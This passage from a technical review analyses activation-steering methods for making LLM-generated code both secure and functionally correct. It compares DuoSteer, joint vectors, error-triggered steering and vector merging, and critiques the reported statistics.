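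| Cross-site scripting | 27.5 → 0.0 → 2.0 | 86.3 → 82.3 → 84.3 | 62.6 → 82.3 → 82.7 |
| Code injection | 23.5 → 15.7 → 11.8 | 29.4 → 37.2 → 41.2 | 22.5 → 31.4 → 36.3 |
| Certificate validation | 19.6 → 19.6 → 19.6 | 72.5 → 76.5 → 78.4 | 58.3 → 61.5 → 63.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 35.3 → 17.6 → 11.8 | 45.1 → 39.2 → 49.0 | 29.2 → 32.3 → 43.2 |

On Qwen, DuoSteer has the highest joint score for every flaw, including path traversal, which it made worse on Llama. But a second vector is less needed on Qwen, because the security vector alone improves the joint score for all five flaws and never lowers correctness by more than six points. Adding the second vector raises the joint score by another 4.6 points on average, compared with 15.7 on Llama. Some of that gain may come from DuoSteer having more settings to search, since the reported result for each method is its best on the test questions.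 Deserialization improves again, but C rises by only four points, compared with 35 on Llama.

A later experiment with cryptographic code also showed a small drawback. When Lu and colleagues added their shared security direction, the share of structurally valid programs fell in four of five models, by 1.7 to 3.2 points. A valid program had to parse or compile and make the required library calls with suitable arguments, but it didn't have to produce the right result. The share of programs that were both secure and valid still rose in all five models, by 2.3 to 9.7 points. Lu and colleagues nevertheless suggest, but have not tested, learning a "complementary direction" from repairs that restore validity and keep the secure choice. This direction would be close to Yan and Yao's correctness vector.

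### Fine-tuning and hints

Yan and Yao also compared DuoSteer with two methods that leave the activations alone. For fine-tuning, they trained all of Llama's weights on 5,000 of its own secure and correct programs, 1,000 for each flaw. For hint prompting, they added a list of pitfalls for the flaw under test to each prompt. These are the joint scores:

| Flaw | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Hints | DuoSteer |
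|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 21.3 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 1.1 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 34.5 | 13.8 | 94.1 |

Hints reduce vulnerabilities more than DuoSteer does for path traversal (to 21.4%) and code injection (to 25.5%). But they lower correctness for every flaw, and for deserialization C drops from 58.8% to 15.7%. As a result, the joint score falls below the unsteered model's for four flaws, though Yan and Yao count three. Wendlinger and colleagues saw a similar loss when they added a comment asking for secure code.

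Fine-tuning does even worse for some flaws. It raises V from 54.9% to 70.6% for cross-site scripting, and for code injection it leaves only one correct program out of 51. Training a model on its own correct programs seems unlikely to always make it this much worse at writing them. The result may reflect a poor training recipe, so it is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The training data also lacked the vulnerable programs that DuoSteer's security vectors depend on for contrast.

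The comparison also favours DuoSteer because it uses separate vectors, heads and strengths for each flaw, with the strengths tuned on the test questions, whereas the fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for all five flaws. To use DuoSteer, a developer would need to know which flaw a task is likely to cause before choosing the vectors. Hint prompting has the same drawback, but SCS-Code avoids it by using a single general vector.

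Adding hints on top of DuoSteer helped only where DuoSteer was weak. The joint score rose from 43.0 to 47.4 for path traversal, still just below the unsteered model, and from 17.2 to 18.9 for code injection. For deserialization it fell from 94.1 to 52.6. Yan and Yao kept the steering strengths they had chosen for prompts without hints, so retuning them might recover some of that loss.

### Why some flaws respond better than others

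One of Yan and Yao's explanations concerns how uniform the fixes in the training pairs are. They had GPT-4.1 label the fix in each within-prompt pair as replacing a dangerous call, adding a check, deleting something, or having no clear pattern. It also labelled the size of each edit as minimal, a moderate restructuring, or a complete rewrite. The last two columns below show V without steering and its change in points under the security vector alone.

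| Flaw | Most common fix | Moderate restructuring | Llama: V, change | Qwen: V, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | replacement, 71.4% | 69.8% | 64.7, −45.1 | 35.3, −17.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | added check, 44.3% | 62.8% | 54.9, −37.3 | 27.5, −27.5 |
| Code injection | replacement, 58.1% | 67.9% | 51.0, −17.7 | 23.5, −7.8 |
| Path traversal | no clear pattern, 63.9% | 49.1% | 32.9, −5.8 | 28.6, −2.9 |
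| Certificate validation | no clear pattern, 57.7% | 40.5% | 5.9, +1.9 | 19.6, 0.0 |

Uniform fixes should help because a steering vector is an average of differences, and differences that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. Given the similarities Lu and colleagues measured, the average of many difference vectors of equal length would keep about 80% of that length if the fixes were all of one kind, but only about 30% if the kinds differed. A mixed set of fixes would therefore give a much weaker push at the same α.

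Code injection doesn't fit this account well, because most of its fixes are replacements but V falls much less than it does for deserialization. Yan and Yao say the code injection replacements are more varied, while the deserialization pairs mostly replace `pickle` or something like it. That is plausible, but their labels don't measure how varied the replacements are.

For edit size, they report a rank correlation of −0.90 with the vulnerability rate after steering, although the figure actually matches the correlation with the change in V on Llama. More moderate restructuring goes with a larger reduction. They suggest that such pairs differ in many places, so the average picks up a general pattern, whereas minimal edits tie the vector to particular tokens. But minimal edits make up only 6–9% of the pairs for every flaw, and the flaws differ mainly in the balance between moderate restructuring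 and complete rewrites, so these data can hardly test that idea. With only five flaws, 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so one would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The Llama results fit even better with a simpler explanation, that flaws with a higher V before steering have more room to improve. The reductions follow exactly the order of the starting values, and certificate validation had almost no room to improve. The Qwen results count against this explanation. Path traversal and cross-site scripting start at nearly the same V there, but V falls by 2.9 points for path traversal and 27.5 for cross-site scripting. The two flaws without a clear fix pattern also respond least on Qwen. Yan and Yao's account predicts this if Qwen's pairs contain the same kinds of fix as Llama's. A more direct test would build two vectors for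 path traversal, one from a single kind of fix and one from a mixture, and compare them on the same model.

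## The case for steering only when an error is expected

SCS-Code and DuoSteer apply their vectors whenever the model writes a program, even if the program would have been correct without steering. This is risky if steering that fixes incorrect programs can also break correct ones. In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng, at De La Salle University in Manila, suggested steering only when the model seems about to make a mistake. Their evidence comes from Gemma-2-2b and MBPP, a benchmark of about 1,000 short Python problems with three tests each.

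### One feature to predict errors, another to steer

Tahimic and Cheng ran Gemma once on each problem and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They passed this activation through a ready-made sparse autoencoder, which turns it into a list of numbers about eight times as long, most of them zero. Each entry shows how active one feature is. Each feature also has a direction in the residual stream, which can serve as a steering vector.

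After discarding features that are common in ordinary text, they searched all 26 layers. To find a feature that predicts errors, they used the t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2 / N_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma_{\text{right}}^2 / N_{\text{right}}}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero values, and $N$ is the number of programs. The feature for steering was chosen by a separation score, which depends only on whether a feature is active, not on how strongly. The score is the share of correct programs on which the feature is active minus the same share for incorrect programs. The selected feature, at layer 16, scored 0.221.

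A feature can have a high t-statistic and still be a poor predictor. Suppose its value averages 6 for 100 wrong programs and 5 for 100 right ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then t is 3.5, which would rarely happen by chance. But the averages are only half a standard deviation apart, so if the values follow bell curves, a random wrong program has a higher value than a random right one only about 64% of the time.

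Gemma's error feature similarly had a t-statistic of 5.68 but an AUC of only about 0.6. Tahimic and Cheng put more weight on its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong programs that get flagged). The error feature scored 0.821, while the best feature for predicting correct code scored 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as detectable anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

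The scores don't support that conclusion, since the two features' F1 scores differ mainly because most of the programs are wrong. Gemma got 70.1% of the problems wrong, so flagging every program as an error would give an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the error feature's. Calling every program correct would give an F1 of 0.460, and the feature for correct code scores higher than that.

### When constant steering pays

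Steering with the layer-16 feature fixed 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. One repaired function was supposed to count each character in a string but had returned zero for every character. Tahimic and Cheng had chosen the steering strength that fixed the most incorrect programs, without considering how many correct ones it broke.

If a share $p$ of programs is right to begin with, constant steering changes the pass rate by

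$$(1-p) \times 0.0404 - p \times 0.1466$$

The net change in pass rate is zero when the pass rate without steering is $p$ = 0.0404 / (0.0404 + 0.1466), or about 21.6%. Steering helps only below that threshold, and Gemma started at 29.9%. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 problems in which Gemma got 116 right and 272 wrong, and steering fixed 11 of the wrong answers and broke 17 of the right ones. The pass rate would therefore have fallen to 28.4%. At the same rates, a model that was right 80% of the time would lose about 11 points, although a better model may well respond differently.

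A trigger changes the calculation. If it flags a share $r$ of the wrong programs and a share $f$ of the right ones, and steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged programs, the change becomes

$$(1-p) \times r \times 0.0404 - p \times f \times 0.1466$$

For Gemma, this is positive only if $r$ is at least 1.55 times $f$. The error feature's precision of 0.703 and recall of 0.985 imply that it flags 268 of the 272 wrong programs but also 113 of the 116 right ones, so $r$ is only 1.01 times $f$. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using this feature to decide when to steer, but at that threshold, doing so would hardly differ from always steering. A stricter threshold would help very little because the feature's AUC is 0.6.

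Better predictors exist. Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-4B's activation at the last prompt token, using 444 programming tasks, in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an AUC of 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered the AUC to 0.842.

Some of that accuracy may come from recognising hard tasks. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Its probe on Qwen2.5-Coder had an AUC of only 0.677, even though it read finished programs. The model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer, did slightly better at 0.703, so a trigger may not need a probe.

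The table shows what such predictors would achieve with Gemma's rates of repair and damage. The two rows with a hypothetical trigger are calculated assuming bell-shaped scores and the best possible threshold.

| When to steer | Programs fixed | Programs broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 29.9% |
| Always | 11 | 17 | 28.4% |
| When the error feature flags the program | 10.8 | 16.6 | 28.4% |
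| Trigger with an AUC of 0.68 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 30.2% |
| Trigger with an AUC of 0.88 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 31.3% |
| Only when the program would be wrong | 11 | 0 | 32.7% |

Even a perfect trigger adds less than three points, because steering repairs few programs. The real gain could be smaller if the trigger mostly flags problems the model can't solve. Di Cicco gave Qwen up to four more attempts at each of 266 failed tasks, with its previous code and the error output, and it solved only 20. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes predicting whether a steering attempt will succeed, which is a more suitable basis for a trigger than predicting errors alone.

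### Correctness, or the ability to write code

Tahimic and Cheng's removal test looks like the strongest evidence for a correctness mechanism in Gemma. Deleting the steering feature's direction from the weights broke far more previously correct programs than deleting a control feature's direction did. But the model then wrote mostly comments or empty strings, so it may need this direction to write any code at all.

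Other results also support this. Adding the feature mainly raises the probability of formatting tokens such as spaces, tabs and comments. It also raises the share of the model's attention on the prompt's test cases by 14.6 percentage points. That could help with correctness, since the tests show what the function should return, but it could equally help the model start writing a function. The control feature came from layer 1, and a feature equally active on coding prompts would have been a stricter control. An edit that left the model writing runnable programs but made more of them fail their tests would be better evidence for a correctness mechanism.

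### Can constant steering improve correctness?

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026) reports much better results without a trigger. It derives a correctness direction in two Qwen2.5-Coder models by contrasting right and wrong code. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, adding the direction raises pass@1 by up to 15.6% in the 1.5B model and 11.0% in the 7B model. Subtracting it lowers pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively. The paper concludes that correctness lies along a single axis, and that steering along this axis can increase or decrease correctness.

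The gains matter more than the losses here, because many disturbances can break a program. If the figures are percentage points, steering must have fixed at least 11% of the 7B model's failing programs, even if it broke no correct ones. That is nearly three times the repair rate in Gemma, and it would mean that constant steering can help. However, "up to" marks these as the best results, and a fixed setting may do less well on new problems.

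Miglani and colleagues found no such gain on the same benchmark. They steered DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They built a difference-in-means vector from passing and failing programs. Pass@1 fell from 43.3% to 38.8% when they added the vector and to 29.8% when they subtracted it. Ten random directions of the same length averaged 42.9%, so the vector's direction seems to have some connection with correctness. In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 with the vector added and 5 with it subtracted.

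Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general direction for correctness is too coarse to repair code. One failing program may need a different loop condition, while another needs a different algorithm, and the average of many such differences may supply neither. DiffuCoder's unusual way of generating code might also contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because steering also fixed few errors in Gemma, which generates code from left to right. Outside code, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly reports that probes could detect hallucinated facts in seven language models, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them at any of six strengths.

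### Aiming at one kind of mistake

If a general direction is too coarse, vectors for specific mistakes should work better. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested a narrow task, filling in a missing type annotation in a Python or TypeScript program. They started with programs for which a model gave the right type, then renamed variables or types and deleted other annotations until the model gave a wrong one. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

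The steering vector was the difference between the models' mean activations on the original and edited programs. Adding it at five adjacent layers corrected 50–60% of the errors in TypeScript, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. The models evidently still encoded the necessary information, so the vector only had to undo the effect of a misleading edit. Steering is unlikely to repair a faulty algorithm as easily.

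The test sets contained only tasks that the model got wrong, so these results don't show how many right answers the vector would break. If it fixed 55% of wrong answers and broke 14.66% of right ones, as in Gemma, constant steering would fix more answers than it broke until the model got about 79% right without steering. The need for a trigger therefore depends as much on the repair rate as on the damage rate.

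In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also try to find the specific mistake. For each line of code, they build a graph of the internal features that led the model to write it, and a classifier uses properties of the graph to predict whether the line is wrong. With an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, the classifier's AUC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. Measures of the model's confidence performed close to chance for Python. The labels came from GPT-4o rather than from running the code, so some may be wrong.

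In the main example, Gemma wrote a binary search that set `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. He and colleagues traced the error to one feature, and when they reran the model with that feature set to zero, it wrote the line correctly. They mention other successful corrections but don't report how often this kind of edit fixes errors or how many correct lines it would break. When set to catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, the detector also flags 78% of the correct ones.

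### Steering with a trigger

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdaRAS, a method that steers only when it predicts from the prompt that the model will fail. It adjusts a small number of neurons whose average activation is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, or the reverse. With Qwen3-1.7B, AdaRAS raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.4 points on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP and their stricter versions.

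Dong and colleagues report that removing the trigger lowers overall performance, because steering then interferes with answers that were already right. But on code, a simpler method without a trigger also improved all four scores, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. It used different neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how much the trigger contributed. On code, neurons chosen from competition maths problems worked as well as, or slightly better than, neurons chosen from code, so AdaRAS may be improving the model's reasoning in general.

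Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, check for errors at every token. They select attention heads whose outputs differ between right and wrong solutions. For a head with output $a$, let μ be its average output over correct solutions, and let the rows of a matrix $B$ be the main directions in which wrong solutions differ from right ones. The method, called MAGS, makes a correction only when the head has moved far enough in those directions:

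$$\text{if } \lVert B(a-\mu)\rVert^2 > \tau, \qquad a \leftarrow a - \alpha B^{\top}B(a-\mu)$$

The threshold τ is a chosen percentile of the values seen in correct solutions. At the 95th percentile, for example, the correction would still trigger at each head on about 5% of the tokens in those solutions. With α = 1, the correction removes the head's whole deviation in the error directions and leaves the rest of its output unchanged.

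Li and colleagues tested MAGS on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, against two steering methods that are always on:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Always on: fixed direction | Always on: fixed rotation | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 60.4 |

On MBPP, constant steering does harm and MAGS helps a little, which supports using a trigger. But on HumanEval, constant steering helps too. MAGS also computes its correction differently from the other two methods, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference. *GAPS* (2026) narrows the intervention further by leaving alone any neuron whose value already looks typical of the desired behaviour.

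Yu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same security vectors with and without a trigger. Correctness rose above the unsteered level only with the trigger, and security was better too, so there was no trade-off between the two aims in that experiment.

A trigger can also fail once the model starts writing. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested steering on medical questions, where constant steering fixed 39 answers and broke 63 out of 300. Using a probe to switch steering on at individual tokens removed most of the harm but brought no reliable gain. The probe had been trained on activations at the last token, and during generation it predicted an error at 93% of tokens, so steering was almost always on.

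Even with an accurate trigger, an intervention may still cause some errors. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a repair that presents information in the prompt again to models that confuse which items belong together. The repair raised DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy from 27.9% to 68.7%, but it lowered another model's from 94.1% to 88.8%. With a trigger, the second model's accuracy fell less, to 91.4%.

For code that must be both secure and correct, steering also has to be triggered by both vulnerabilities and functional errors. The insecure `load` function that calls `pickle.loads` returns the user's settings and passes its test, so even a perfect predictor of test failures would not trigger steering. Yu and colleagues' trigger targets vulnerabilities, so it would miss a secure function that returns the wrong settings. Yan and Yao apply their correctness vector to every output, but they could use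 separate triggers for it and the security vector. Li and colleagues describe a version of MAGS with separate heads and thresholds for each aim. They expect different aims to select different heads, but this may not hold for code, since DuoSteer's two sets of heads overlap considerably for deserialization.

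## Direct tests of one vector for both aims

DuoSteer needs extra training pairs, a second ranking of heads and a second strength to tune, which is only worthwhile if no single vector does as well. Yan and Yao tested a joint vector built from secure, correct code against vulnerable, incorrect code, and it did badly. But they also tried a plain security vector in three places in the model, and in several cases it improved both security and correctness.

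### When two vectors amount to one

Suppose a method adds a security vector $v_s$ and a correctness vector $v_c$ to the same activation, each with its own strength:

$$x + \alpha_s v_s + \alpha_c v_c = x + w, \qquad w = \alpha_s v_s + \alpha_c v_c$$

Once the strengths are fixed, this is the same as adding the single vector $w$. In the invented DuoSteer example, the head in both sets received a total change of 3 × (0.5, −0.2) + 5 × (0.1, 0.3) = (2.0, 0.9), so adding the single vector (2.0, 0.9) would have had the same effect. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) sum their vectors this way whenever two belong at the same layer.

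DuoSteer as a whole is also one vector in this sense. The outputs of Llama's 1,024 heads, joined end to end, form a list of 131,072 numbers. DuoSteer adds the same vector to this list at every token, with zeros for the heads it doesn't change.

So the number of vectors matters less than it seems. The methods differ in which examples the vectors come from, where in the model researchers add them, and how many strengths researchers tune separately. But one fixed vector can replace several only if their strengths are fixed. If each vector has its own trigger, the total change varies from token to token.

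"One vector" can also mean one vector for every kind of flaw, as in SCS-Code. The joint vector is specific to one flaw, as are the vectors in DuoSteer and those of Yu and colleagues, so testing it shows only whether one vector can serve both safety and correctness.

### The joint vector

The joint vector is itself a sum of a correctness difference and a security difference. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation of a group of programs:

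$$\bar{x}_{\text{secure, correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{vulnerable, incorrect}} = (\bar{x}_{\text{secure, correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{secure, incorrect}}) + (\bar{x}_{\text{secure, incorrect}} - \bar{x}_{\text{vulnerable, incorrect}})$$

The first bracket is the contrast DuoSteer uses for its correctness vector. The second is a security contrast among programs that don't work. The joint vector always adds the two in equal proportion.

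Suppose the security difference is (3, 0) and the correctness difference is (0, 2), so the joint vector is (3, 2). With separate strengths of 3 and 5, a method can move an activation by (9, 10). The joint vector can't produce this shift. At α = 3 it gives (9, 6), too little for correctness, and at α = 5 it gives (15, 10), too much for security.

Yan and Yao applied the joint vector at causally ranked heads in Llama. The table shows its best result for each flaw, in percent. The last column gives the joint score of the plain security vector at its causal heads.

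| Flaw | V: unsteered → joint vector | C: unsteered → joint vector | C(1−V): unsteered → joint vector | C(1−V): security vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 → 40.0 | 72.9 → 55.7 | 48.9 → 33.4 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 49.0 | 90.2 → 84.3 | 40.7 → 43.0 | 64.6 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 55.0 | 25.5 → 23.5 | 12.5 → 10.6 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 → 13.7 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 38.8 → 35.6 | 56.0 |
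| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 49.0 | 58.8 → 74.5 | 20.8 → 38.0 | 44.1 |

DuoSteer's joint scores are 6.6 to 56.1 points higher. The joint vector improves both security and correctness only for deserialization, where eight more of the 51 programs were correct and eight fewer were vulnerable. For three flaws it raises V, by two to five programs each. These increases are small enough that they could be chance, but there is no sign of better security.

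Yan and Yao blame the shared strength, which they say makes correctness collapse at moderate α for flaws such as cross-site scripting. Yet at its best setting for that flaw, the joint vector gives a C of 84.3%, slightly above DuoSteer's 82.3%. The two differ much more on security, where the joint vector's V is 49.0% and DuoSteer's is 3.9%. Stronger settings may have removed more vulnerabilities but also broken the code, so the search for the best joint score ended at a weak setting. This is hard to check because the paper doesn't give the strength or the number of heads behind these results.

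The equal proportions may not be the main problem either. On Llama, DuoSteer's best security strength was between 0.6 and 2 times its correctness strength, which isn't very far from one to one.

The choice of examples could matter more. In the running example, the joint contrast compares the `json.loads` version of `load` with the version that unpickles the data and returns only the names of the settings. It leaves out the plain `pickle.loads` version, which works but is vulnerable, and the empty function, which is secure but useless. The data therefore don't show which part of the difference comes from security. If broken programs differ from working ones much more than vulnerable programs differ from secure ones, the joint vector will mostly point towards working code.

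The plain security vector has a higher joint score than the joint vector for four of the five flaws, even though its examples weren't chosen for correctness. The joint vector's poor results are therefore weak evidence against using a single vector.

### A plain security vector in three places

Yan and Yao placed the plain security vector at causal heads, at the heads with the most accurate probes, and in the whole residual stream at the layer with the most accurate probe. The last of these is closest to SCS-Code. Here are the results for the layer and for the probe-ranked heads:

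| Flaw | V: unsteered | V: layer | V: probe heads | C: unsteered | C: layer | C: probe heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 72.9 | 70.0 | 77.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 23.5 | 52.9 | 90.2 | 74.5 | 90.2 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 41.2 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 39.2 | 23.5 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 70.6 |

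For deserialization, the vector improves security and correctness in both places. At the layer, it also improves both for certificate validation, although V was already low and the change is two programs. On Qwen, the security vector at causal heads also improves both for code injection.

Steering for certificate validation worked best at layer 32, Llama's last. No later layer processes the change, so the vector acts almost directly on the choice of the next token. This direct effect might be enough to fix the flaw, since the fix can be as small as leaving `verify=False` out of a web request, but it doesn't explain why eight more programs were correct.

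Averaged over the five flaws, the methods compare as follows on Llama:

| Method | Change in V | Change in C | Mean C(1−V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 32.3 |
| Joint vector | −0.5 | −1.9 | 32.1 |
| Security vector, probe-ranked heads | −8.8 | +6.0 | 42.2 |
| Security vector, causal heads | −20.8 | −6.1 | 42.2 |
| Security vector, one layer | −13.0 | +1.8 | 43.6 |
| DuoSteer | −26.1 | +7.5 | 57.9 |

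Averaged across flaws, only the causal-head placement of the security vector trades correctness for security, although Yan and Yao write that all three placements do. Layer steering lowers correctness by 15.7 points for cross-site scripting, but gains on other flaws outweigh that loss. DuoSteer has the highest mean joint score by a wide margin, though much of its lead comes from deserialization. Without that flaw, its mean is 48.8, compared with 43.8 for layer steering. For path traversal, DuoSteer scores below the unsteered model, while layer steering scores slightly above it.

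For deserialization, the effect of a single-vector intervention on correctness varied with where the vector was applied. At 64 causal heads, the security vector lowered V by 45.1 points and C by 3.9. At 64 probe-ranked heads, it lowered V by 41.2 points and raised C by 11.8. The strengths also differed (3 and 5), so the choice of heads may not account for the whole difference.

The method of estimating the vector also matters. Yan and Yao tried steering with the linear probe's weights instead of the difference in means. For deserialization, at layer 9 with α = 3, the difference in means gave a V of 39.2% and a C of 70.6%. The probe's weights gave a V of 58.8% and a C of 49.0%, which is below the unsteered C.

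### Comparing vectors at the same site

Lu and colleagues provide a larger comparison in which only the vector changes. They built one security vector per model from their cryptographic repairs and another from the same programs with SCS-Code's multiple-choice recipe. They then gave both vectors the same length and added them at the same layer, with the same prompts. Each model wrote 6,000 programs per vector. The table gives changes in percentage points from the unsteered model, where "valid" means structurally valid rather than tested:

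| Model | SCS-Code recipe: secure | SCS-Code recipe: valid | SCS-Code recipe: both | Repair vector: secure | Repair vector: valid | Repair vector: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +13.4 | −0.1 | +11.0 | +15.0 | −3.2 | +9.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B | +5.2 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +10.4 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.0 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +10.8 | −2.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +5.3 | −1.7 | +2.3 |
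| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +0.3 | −3.1 | −0.9 | +6.9 | −2.2 | +5.0 |

With CodeGemma, either vector makes programs both more secure and more often valid. With Llama, the SCS-Code recipe produces most of the repair vector's security gain with almost none of its loss in validity, so steering towards security with one vector doesn't have to cause that loss. This result doesn't hold for DeepSeek, where the SCS-Code recipe reduces validity more and barely improves security. The recipe might work better at a different layer or strength.

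These experiments also suggest that more specialised vectors aren't necessarily better. Lu and colleagues made a separate vector for each of 40 combinations of programming language and type of misuse. In all five models, the single shared vector produced more programs that were both secure and valid than the specialised vectors did, although the lead ranged from 4.9 points in Llama to less than 0.1 in DeepSeek.

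### Merging other behaviours

Experiments on other behaviours show some ways a merged vector can fail. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues merged five behaviour vectors at one layer of Llama 2. They tried eight versions, summing or averaging the vectors, scaling each by its own best strength or not, and adding or subtracting the result. Only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction. The merged vectors generally moved attitudes to immigration in the opposite direction.

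The design made success difficult, though. Half of the versions took the mean of five vectors, which leaves each with a fifth of its strength, so weak effects were likely. The others used either no weights or strengths tuned for one behaviour at a time, and no version had strengths tuned for the combination.

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, explain why such tuning is necessary. Longer vectors dominate a sum, and vectors that aren't perpendicular change each other's effect. If two vectors of length one have cosine similarity ρ, the total push along the first is

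$$\alpha_1 + \rho\,\alpha_2$$

In a small Llama model, the vectors for concise and expert tones had a similarity of −0.45, so adding both at strength 1 gives each tone a push of only 0.55. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, so the same strengths give each a push of 1.46. Raising the strengths to about 1.82 for the first pair and lowering them to about 0.68 for the second would restore a push of 1. One summed vector can therefore correct for this kind of interference, but the right strength for each behaviour depends on all the others.

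ORBIT avoids choosing these strengths by rotating the activation towards a combined target and skipping tokens that already show the desired traits. In tests on tone and personality, it produced stronger and more balanced changes than a plain sum. ORBIT differs from adding one fixed vector because the change it makes depends on the activation.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) aimed to make Llama 2 less sycophantic without making it less warm, a problem that resembles lost correctness in code. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 85.0 to 46.0, but warmth also fell from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector in the usual way raised warmth to only 30.0, and sycophancy rose to 51.5.

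Ogasawara and colleagues then switched to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, moved the activation along those axes and converted it back. Sycophancy stayed at 51.5 and warmth rose to 42.0. But adding fixed amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ in these coordinates and converting back gives

$$x + a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the original trait directions. This is an ordinary weighted sum, so the improvement probably comes from different step sizes rather than from the change of coordinates. A second version, which sets each coordinate to a target value instead of adding a fixed amount, raised warmth only to 43.0. Better-chosen strengths thus seem to recover part of the lost warmth at a single site, but far from all of it.

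Adding two vectors can also work when they are nearly perpendicular. In their three-way test, Kang and colleagues steered output language at an early layer, and both brevity and compliance with harmful requests at a middle layer, where the two vectors amounted to a single combined vector. In all four models, steering achieved the three aims together better than written instructions did, but the instructions were a weak baseline because prompted models often refused to answer. When they combined only language and brevity, each at its own layer, steering generally did worse than instructions, so using separate layers didn't guarantee success.

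Wang and colleagues found that one combined edit to a model's weights can improve code on both measures. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026), they fine-tuned one copy of a model on secure code and another on vulnerable code. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gives two "task vectors", $\tau_{\text{sec}}$ and $\tau_{\text{insec}}$, which they combine into a single change:

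$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{sec}} - \theta\,\tau_{\text{insec}}$$

Across six code models, this raised the share of CodeGuard+ programs that were both functional and secure by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points. Both examples in each training pair implement the same intended function, which may help preserve correctness without a separate correctness vector. The result doesn't carry over directly to steering, because a weight change affects each activation differently, while a steering vector adds the same amount every time.

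### The missing comparison

None of these experiments adds separately estimated security and correctness vectors at the same site in a code model and tunes the strength of each. Yan and Yao compare DuoSteer with the joint vector, but the two methods differ in the examples, the placement and the number of strengths, so we can't tell from their result which of these differences matters.

A fairer test would compute DuoSteer's two vectors for a flaw at the same set of heads and search over the strengths at which to add them together. Comparing the best sum with the joint vector at those heads would show the effect of using better examples and choosing the proportions freely. Comparing it with DuoSteer would show the effect of choosing heads separately for each vector. If the sum did as well as DuoSteer, one vector would be enough, and ranking a second set of heads would be unnecessary.

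Each method should also be tested with the same number of settings. Yan and Yao list five strengths and four numbers of heads, or 20 settings for one vector. Two vectors that could each use any of these settings would have 400 combinations, and on 51 questions, the best of 400 will probably look better than the best of 20 partly by luck.

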